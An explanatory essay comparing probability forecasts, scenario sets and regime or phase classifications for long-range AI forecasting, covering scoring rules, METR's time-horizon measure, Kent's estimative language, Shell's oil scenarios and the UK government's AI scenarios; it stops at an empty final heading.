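# Classifying AI futures or assigning probabilities to them: two approaches to long-range forecasting

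## Three ways to describe the future of AI

Long-range AI forecasting is the practice of describing how capable artificial intelligence may become over the coming years or decades, and how soon. Governments, AI companies and research funders depend on it because many of their decisions, such as where to build power lines or which safety research to fund, take years to produce results. The field has no settled method. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews tools ranging from novels to expert surveys and role-playing exercises, and concludes that none reliably predicts how AI will develop. Most forecasts that reach planners take one of three forms: a probability, a set of scenarios, or a classification of the conditions that might hold.

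On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, the news site Digg reported that month. His earlier figure was 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can. Minimal AGI is an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people perform.

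In February 2026, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for the future of AI. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and decline to assign probabilities to them.

Another way to describe the future of AI is to classify the forms it could take. One classification that many AI researchers use separates progress in which each new AI system speeds up work on the next from progress at a pace set by human researchers. It does not give a date or a probability, but observers can look for evidence of which kind of progress is happening, as the evaluator METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

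On January 1, 2028, people will be able to check whether Legg's event has happened. They can't check the OECD's scenarios this way, because the OECD never claimed that any one of them would occur. The distinction between self-feeding progress and other progress can be judged by how useful it is, but it can hardly be false. A weather service can check thousands of its forecasts every year and drop a method that fails. Nobody has built AGI before, and people can't postpone the plans that depend on it until someone does. The question is therefore what a planner gains and loses with each form of description when the events are years away and have no close precedent.

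### Scenarios, and why probabilities do not spread over them

A scenario set describes a few futures, presented as plausible and usually without probabilities. But people use the word "scenario" for three different kinds of writing, and readers who confuse them are likely to misuse them.

Some scenarios describe what the author expects to happen. *AI 2027*, a date-by-date account of very rapid progress, is often read this way. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the actual pace of AI research with the scenario's timeline and finds that research is several months ahead. Exploratory scenarios, such as the OECD's four, describe what could happen, so that planners can test a policy against several futures and see where it fails. A normative scenario starts from a goal and works backwards to the steps that would reach it, and its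 quality does not depend on how likely the goal is. A government that wants every hospital to have safe AI diagnosis by 2035 might write one to find out what it must do by 2028.

It often makes no sense to assign a probability to each member of an exploratory set, because the set is not a partition. A partition is a set of categories that covers every possibility without overlapping. For example, "before 2028", "from 2028 to 2035" and "after 2035 or never" form a partition of the arrival dates of AGI. Exactly one category in a partition will turn out to be true, so the probabilities must add up to 1.

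Scenario writers seldom try to cover every possible future without overlap. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* warns that the future may involve elements from all of its scenarios, so they overlap. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were thought-provoking and diverse, and a set chosen that way can leave large gaps. Even the OECD's four scenarios, which range from slow to fast progress, leave gaps. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine capabilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, which allows almost two million combinations. Most are far-fetched, but many plausible ones, such as AI that reasons very well but handles objects badly, fall between the four scenarios. The paper adds eight variants to cover some of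 them.

Suppose a planner has two scenarios, "AI transforms the job market" and "one country dominates AI", and gives each a 50% probability. The total is 100%, which seems right, but both could happen, or neither. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither, and the planner has not prepared for neither happening.

The details that make a story about the future vivid and useful in a workshop also make it less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 11%.

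A conditional forecast offers one way to connect numbers with scenarios. It is a probability or estimate that holds only if a stated scenario or event occurs: for example, a 40% chance that unemployment passes 10% by 2032 if AI progress accelerates. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that planners need more forecasts of this kind. Hearing that an event has a 20% chance, they point out, tells an official little about whether a particular policy would shift that chance. Conditional forecasts do combine into an overall probability, by the rule

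P(E) = P(E | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(E | S₂) × P(S₂) + …

where E is the event, the S's are the scenarios, and the bar means "given". The rule holds only when the scenarios form a partition. Over an overlapping set it counts some futures twice.

### Regimes, phases and deep uncertainty

A regime is a range of conditions within which a system behaves in one qualitative way, such as growing steadily or accelerating. Water in a pipe flows smoothly up to a certain speed and then becomes turbulent, and an engineer who knows only the smooth regime will miscalculate the pressure at higher speeds. Self-feeding AI progress is a regime because it changes the rule that links today's capability to next year's, so a trend line fitted under the old rule may mislead. "Fast AI progress" is not a regime, because it describes only an amount.

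A phase classification is an ordered scale of states with stated thresholds, often with actions attached to each state. Legg gives a phase scale as well as a probability. The scale runs from minimal AGI through full AGI (which would cover exceptional human feats such as new scientific theories) to artificial superintelligence, but it has no actions attached. Sarma and colleagues address actions in their advice on triggers, which are observable events that planners agree in advance will prompt an action or a review. They suggest that planners revisit any assumption that rests on longer timelines if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Unlike a regime, which describes how the system is moving, a phase is a measure of how far it has got. If its thresholds are clear, a phase scale is also a partition, because the world is in exactly one phase at any moment.

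Many advocates of scenarios and classifications justify them by citing deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on probabilities, on the right model, or on the list of outcomes. Roulette is not deeply uncertain, because its outcomes and odds are known, but the future of AI arguably is. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference, since automating all labour also requires firms to adopt the machines. Yet Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about timelines, and a better definition will not settle that kind of dispute.

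### How to score a probability

A probability forecast assigns a number from 0 to 1 to an event that can later be checked, though checking can be hard. Under Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must first pass a comprehensive suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to it must then fail to find a weak point after months of searching. A system that appeared in November 2027 might still be under examination when the deadline passed, so anyone scoring the 65% forecast needs to decide beforehand how to count that case.

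A single forecast shows little about a forecaster's skill. If minimal AGI arrives by the forecast date, someone who said 65% looks better than someone who said 40%, but both allowed for either result. Over many forecasts, one can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help residents tell which days are more likely to be wet.

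Scoring rules also give credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain and wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The logarithmic score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually took place:

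Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

Lower is better here too, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69. Over several questions one takes the average. Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, who answer the same three questions:

| Outcome | Ada's forecast | Brier | Log | Ben's forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
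| Did not happen | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 3.51 |
| Did not happen | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.18 | 0.51 | | 0.31 | 1.18 |

Both forecasters leaned the right way on the first and third questions and the wrong way on the second. Ben's forecasts were bolder, which barely improved his score where he was right, and he finished behind someone who had answered 0.5 throughout. His one bad miss counts much more heavily under the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores infinity. The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare disasters. If a catastrophe occurs, prior forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

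Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a real belief. Suppose someone believes the probability is q but announces p. The Brier score that this person should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the announcement. The squared term is smallest when p equals q, so announcing a higher or lower probability than one believes worsens the score on average. Scoring by the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 65% and says so should expect a gap of 0.455, but could cut it to 0.35 by announcing 100%. Even a proper rule gives less incentive for honesty when only first place in a tournament wins a prize, since a wild guess may then offer the best chance of winning. It also gives little incentive to a forecaster who expects nobody to check the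 forecast in 2040.

### METR's time horizon as a yardstick

Forecasts, scenarios and triggers all require something to measure. For AI since 2025, that has often been the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced this measure. It put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

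METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

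P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the point at which the curve crosses one half. If β were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who knows the project, and the tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

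Equal proportional gains in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for error in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

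The horizons of the most capable models are becoming hard to measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of that year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by March METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Even allowing for a 95% interval being wider than Cotra's 60% one, the error in measuring a single existing model was about as large as Cotra's uncertainty over most of a year of progress. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,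 2026) reported that the problem was growing. The OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario has AI systems doing professional tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, which is ten times the length at which METR's warning begins.

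## The case for assigning probabilities

Most people who publish long-range probabilities accept that the numbers are rough, but they think planners rely on probabilities anyway and do better when they state them. The best-known advocate of this approach is Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who ran a team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Each year the team gave the name "superforecasters" to its top 2% of performers on questions that resolved within months. Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts about AI and other large risks. Platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who signs up. Bayesian decision theorists supply the philosophical basis by treating a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, which lets people assign one to an event that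 has never happened.

### Every choice implies a probability

Suppose a government can pay a cost C for a precaution that fully prevents a loss L, and the loss would otherwise occur with probability p. A government that pays loses C whatever happens. One that doesn't pay should expect to lose p × L on average. Paying is therefore the better choice when

C < p × L, or equivalently p > C / L

If the precaution costs 10 and the loss would be 200, the threshold is 10/200, or 5%. An official should pay for the precaution if she thinks the chance of the loss is 8%, but not if she thinks it is 3%. She doesn't need an exact figure, only enough confidence about whether the chance is above or below 5%.

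The rule also lets us infer a range for p from a decision. Officials who accept these costs and still reject the precaution have acted as if p were below 5%, even if they insist that nobody can put a probability on the event.

In 2022 this argument came up in a dispute with the essayist Nassim Taleb and several colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade". They thought tournaments on everyday political questions had no bearing on extreme events, and favoured precaution wherever a danger could spread through a whole system. But they accepted that some warnings are frivolous. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) ask how improbable a disaster story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider must become before even Taleb's side would ignore it. Any answer is a probability threshold. Tetlock and his co-authors also imagine a US president whose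 estimate of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019. A pandemic would still be unlikely, but every precaution with a threshold between those two figures would have become worth taking.

It is hard to infer a probability from someone's behaviour. An official who refuses to pay for the precaution may think the loss would be 100 rather than 200, which raises the threshold to 10%, or may have no money left this year. The rule also assumes that the precaution works. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles, and Sarma and colleagues complain that a forecast alone doesn't help with this. A single threshold also covers only the choice between one precaution and doing nothing, whereas AI planners usually have several options. The argument does show that someone who has to decide can't avoid a judgement about likelihood, but not that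 the judgement will be good.

### Words can hide disagreement

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. If some precaution had been worth taking only when the probability of an attack was above 50%, board members who had agreed on the wording would have disagreed about taking the precaution without knowing it.

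A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

Kent's remedy was a table that tied five phrases to numbers, with "almost certain" at 93% and "probable" at 75%. Some colleagues laughed at it, and Kent gave up on printing it in every estimate. Many organisations now have such a table, but readers seldom look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports, containing phrases such as "very likely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They then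 measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so an answer of 1–15% shared 10 points of a total span of 19, or 53%. With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. Adding a link to the official table raised it only to 39%, because fewer than half of the readers who had the link clicked on it. Putting the numbers in brackets beside the words raised the overlap to 66%.

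British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40–50%. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz on such phrases, and *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that the answers of more than 5,000 people varied most for that one. The participants were volunteers, so the exact spread may not hold for officials, but Kent's board members were professionals and did no better.

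A probability makes clear how likely a speaker thinks an event is, but listeners need more information to decide whether to worry. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe and described this as optimism, which baffled experts. The figure would have been easier to interpret alongside the cost of precautions and the loss a catastrophe would cause.

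Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible", with no adjective and no odds, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose likelihood they could not judge. He hoped the bare word would prompt readers to make contingency plans. Someone who thinks AGI by 2040 is such an event can therefore accept everything Kent wrote about "serious possibility" and still refuse to give a number.

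### Numbers can be scored

An analyst who writes "serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. If analysts give numbers, others can calculate a Brier score, see whose forecasts deserve trust, and show forecasters where they go wrong. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a president would be more likely to act on a warning if the people giving it had a measured record. Better forecasters also raise fewer false alarms. In a rough illustration based on tournament results, a superforecaster who catches half of the real threats raises a false alarm in 16% of the cases where there is no threat, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. Officials still have to decide how many false alarms to accept, which depends on the cost of acting on a warning (C) and the loss if they fail to act on a real threat (L).

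Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, rounded each to the midpoint of its category on a verbal scale, and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, for instance, every forecast above 50% became 75%.

| Verbal scale | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
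|---|---|---|
| Two categories (such as "we judge that…") | 31% | 562% |
| Three categories (low, moderate, high confidence) | 12% | 236% |
| Seven categories (official US scale) | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so low. If an event happens, a forecast of 98% scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 75% worsens the score to 0.0625. Most forecasters lost almost no accuracy with a scale of seven well-chosen phrases. The loss of accuracy is therefore a strong reason to avoid vague phrases such as "we judge that", but only a weak reason to prefer percentages to a good scale of phrases whose meanings readers know.

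People made these forecasts 76 days, on average, before the question closed. Long-range forecasters have to wait years for a score, and there is little record of their accuracy so far. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) admit that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for threats to human survival, and they suggest two ways to shorten the wait. Organisers can ask about early warning signs that would appear within a few years. They can also use reciprocal scoring, in which they split top forecasters at random into two teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. Feedback then takes days. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the true answer. But two teams with the same blind spot could score well while both being wrong. Karger and colleagues also argue that even if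 forecasts improved only one to five years out, policymakers could use them to adjust their plans in time.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They do not object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, where forecasters can build up a track record.

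Insurers can justify a probability with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, as when they estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the crashes of comparable drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A well-tested theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, yet scientists can estimate the risk, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

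That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had four months of discussion and an incentive to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially changed the other's views. If a precaution is justified only when the risk is above 1%, the two medians lead to opposite decisions.

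Past scores can't easily show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. They estimate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and about a trillion using the Brier score, and they conclude that nobody could ever detect such exaggeration.

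That conclusion is too strong, because their calculation mixes rare events with common ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated rare events. If those forecasts are accurate, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). If none happens, the forecaster has probably exaggerated the probabilities. A tournament about rare events alone could therefore expose this habit. However, it wouldn't supply the reference class that AI lacks, so a forecaster who did well on 300 questions about bank failures and earthquakes might still forecast AI very badly.

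### Does a vague judgement do any better?

Defenders of probabilities reply that vague judgements have the same faults. An official who calls the risk of extinction "negligible" also has no reference class, tested theory or track record, and the word makes this harder to notice. The reply also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who make a judgement about probabilities without giving a number when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk.

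The reply is convincing when someone must decide now and the only alternative to a number is a word like "likely". It is less convincing when people give the number more authority than they would give the word, because they expect a percentage to come from a method. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts who turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. By then, people may mistake a guess for a finding.

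They also argue that a government owes reasons to the people its policies burden. If it restricts the release of open AI models, developers who lose out can fairly ask why, and "the median forecast was 3%" is as poor an answer as "experts consider the risk serious". The demand for reasons therefore counts equally against burdensome restrictions based on an unexplained probability and those based on an unexplained verbal judgement.

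The reply fails for very small probabilities. If a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 10 million, it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above one in a million, and no one can reliably tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk. Here a number is worse than a vague judgement, because it makes the decision depend on meaningless digits. Some people count all future generations in the loss from extinction, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, though nobody knows at what point they stop helping. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) answers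 that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks.

### Stating a range

A forecaster who can't defend 3% may be able to defend "between 1% and 20%", a range that philosophers call an imprecise probability. The cost rule can be applied to such ranges. If the threshold is 5%, an official should pay for the precaution when the range is 10–30% but not when it is 0.1–2%. The rule doesn't settle the decision when the range is 1–20%, because the threshold falls inside it.

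Low-cost precautions are often easy to agree on, even when people disagree about the risk. If the cost is 0.1 and the loss is 200, the threshold probability for acting is 0.05%. Both medians from the 2022 tournament are well above that, so the typical expert and the typical superforecaster could both support the precaution even though their risk estimates differ eightfold. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, though they add that the policies should help even if the risk is negligible.

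When the threshold falls inside the range, the official needs another rule. One option is to act on the upper end, which suits people who would regret a missed disaster far more than wasted money. Friedman and colleagues favour the midpoint. They reason that if the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the official should act exactly as if it were 10.5%. Supporters of imprecise probabilities object that the forecaster had no evidence for treating the figures in the range as equally likely.

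A probability range is useful even to someone who acts on its midpoint, because a wide range is a reason to pay for research before deciding. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and an untested drug might have a 50% chance of working. Both justify the same bet today, but a trial could move the drug's chance to 5% or 95%, while more study of the coin would leave its chance at 50%.

A single number can also mislead readers about what a forecaster believes. A forecaster might think the chance of a catastrophe is most likely 0.1% but see one chance in ten that it is really 10%. Under a proper scoring rule, they get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1.1%, which is eleven times the figure they find most plausible.

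Ranges are hard to score, because a forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong. Kent's table avoided this problem by giving each phrase a central figure and a margin, so "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Readers could score the 75% and still see how little precision the analyst claimed.

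## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Some planners think even honest probabilities encourage people to prepare for the most likely future and neglect the rest. They prefer to describe several futures in detail and ask what an organisation would do in each. Their favourite precedent is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, whose planners wrote scenarios of a supply crisis before one began in October 1973. The economist Pierre Wack directed that work from 1971 to 1981.

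In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often accurate. Most assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well in calm years and managers come to trust them. Then they miss the upheavals that ruin a strategy. In the summer of 1981, for example, five prominent forecasters predicted a median of 2.1% growth in the US economy for 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack wanted managers to study the forces behind such upheavals, since he did not expect better forecasters to solve the problem.

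### Shell and the oil shock

Wack's first scenarios failed. At Shell's French subsidiary, his team took two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's restrictive oil laws, gave each two outcomes, and wrote up the four combinations. In 1971 the planners produced four scenarios for the whole company, with different assumptions about oil taxes, growth and rival fuels. The stories were consistent but of no use to managers, who already knew that gas might be scarce or plentiful. Wack calls such sets "first-generation" scenarios, because they only quantify obvious uncertainties.

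The team then looked for outcomes that were already settled. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, Wack points out, cities downstream are certain to be affected within days. For oil, the planners compared each exporting country's reserves with the amount of money it could usefully spend, and found that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia, for example, could not spend all the income its oil could bring in, and Indonesia had too little oil. Countries with large reserves would therefore do better to leave oil in the ground, just as American, European and Japanese imports were about to rise faster than before, so a steep price rise looked unavoidable.

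In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three began with a disruption of supply around 1975 and differed in how governments and companies responded. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, and the team wrote them to show managers how much they were taking for granted when they ordered more tankers and refineries. One of these needed three miracles. First, explorers would have to find enough new oil in every major region at once. Second, exporters would have to sell it all even as inflation eroded the proceeds. Third, supply would have to escape any interruption from war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's own explorers gave each region a 30% chance of success. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the first miracle alone would have had a probability of less than 3%.

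Managers liked the presentations, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that a scenario is useless unless it changes a manager's mental model, the picture of the world the manager uses to judge which decisions make sense. For 1973 the team therefore started from the disruption and told each part of the company what it stood to lose. It told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions and refinery managers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the crisis by 5 and 15 years to show managers how much they would regret preparing too early.

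It is unclear how much the scenarios helped Shell. The crisis came about two years earlier than in the 1972 scenarios, and Wack, writing twelve years later about his own programme, gives no figure for what Shell gained. He believes the scenarios led the company to give its national businesses more freedom, which helped them adjust. But he also writes that the embargo of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts, so nobody can separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo.

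Later writers made bolder claims. The management magazine strategy+business credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors to the 1973 crisis, the price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. This list means little without a count of the scenarios that did not come true. Harvard Business Review (2013) is more careful, crediting the planners with foreseeing the crises only "to some extent". *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives in Oxford, accuses management writers of turning the scenarios into a myth. A study by Shell's rival BP also predicted that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would restrict supply. Shell also used its scenarios to influence outsiders, for example by alerting British and American policymakers to the threat from OPEC.

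Shell is also a poor example of planning without likelihoods. Wack describes the disruption scenarios as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team regarded a rapid rise in oil prices as certain. They were unsure only about when it would come, how large it would be and how everyone would react. The case better supports Wack's habit of separating what is settled from what is not before writing scenarios. In AI, the settled part might include the data centres that companies have already begun to build, but nobody has an equally firm basis for predicting how capable the systems inside them will be.

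### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published an unusually clear method for building a set of AI scenarios. It wrote its first set, available as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The team began with five uncertainties: how capable AI systems become, who controls and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. This gives 32 combinations (2⁵), far too many for a workshop.

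To cut the number down, GO-Science tested each outcome against every other. Ten outcomes make 40 pairs, leaving out the opposite extremes of the same uncertainty, and each pair that fails the test removes 8 of the 32 combinations. A team might decide, for instance, that very weak AI systems could not also be in use everywhere, and would then drop every combination that contains both. The checks left 13 combinations. Experts voted for the five that they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each. The finished scenarios have scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

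| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for cooperation. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out benign futures because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers problems to solve. Anyone who treated the five as a fair sample of what might happen would be too pessimistic.

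GO-Science warned that parts of the set might soon become outdated, and they did. It replaced the set in June 2026, citing METR's estimate that the 50% time horizon had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users had also roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a system at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and US policy had shifted from safety towards growth. Reviewers' comments led the team to treat the spread of AI and its effect on jobs as separate uncertainties, since companies might use AI everywhere and still keep their staff. The new set therefore has six uncertainties.

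In two of the new scenarios AI progress slows by 2030, in two it continues, and in one it takes off. The pairs show how similar AI capabilities could lead to different outcomes, which a forecast of capability alone can't show. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In the second, employers push people out of most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. A minister who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still need to prepare for both.

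Critics can fairly object that "plausible" is itself a judgement of likelihood, since a team that drops a combination as implausible has decided that it is too improbable to include. Scenario writers can answer that this judgement is much easier to make than a probability estimate. If one expert gives a future a 5% chance and another gives it 40%, both can agree to include it, because they need to agree only that its probability is above some minimum. But scenario writers rarely state the minimum, and they don't all use the same one. In the 2026 UK set, even the lowest capability score stands for AI systems substantially better than today's. Only four months earlier, the OECD had included a future in which progress stalls. Readers can't tell whether the two teams disagreed about how likely a stall was or about how unlikely a future must be before planners can ignore it.

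GO-Science puts the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its report. The scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so it would make no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%. Governments also have a reason to leave out probabilities, because the chance that a scenario comes true depends partly on what its readers do. The scenarios assume that the UK government takes no new action, so that officials can test policies on them, but GO-Science's 2023 report calls it implausible that a government would really do nothing until 2030.

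However, readers who get no probabilities will supply their own. An official who can afford only one programme will lean towards the future that seems most likely, or perhaps the one with the most vivid story. Two officials who agree about the scenarios can then disagree about the odds without knowing it, as Kent's board members did over "serious possibility". This does no harm if one policy beats the alternatives in all five futures, because it is then the best choice whatever the odds. The Government Office for Science counts training more people to use AI safely as a "low regret" policy because it improves every scenario. But when a policy does well in some scenarios and badly in others, the official needs odds to decide. RAND and Metaculus accept this limit in *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a proposal to combine scenario planning with crowd forecasts.

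### The OECD's four speeds

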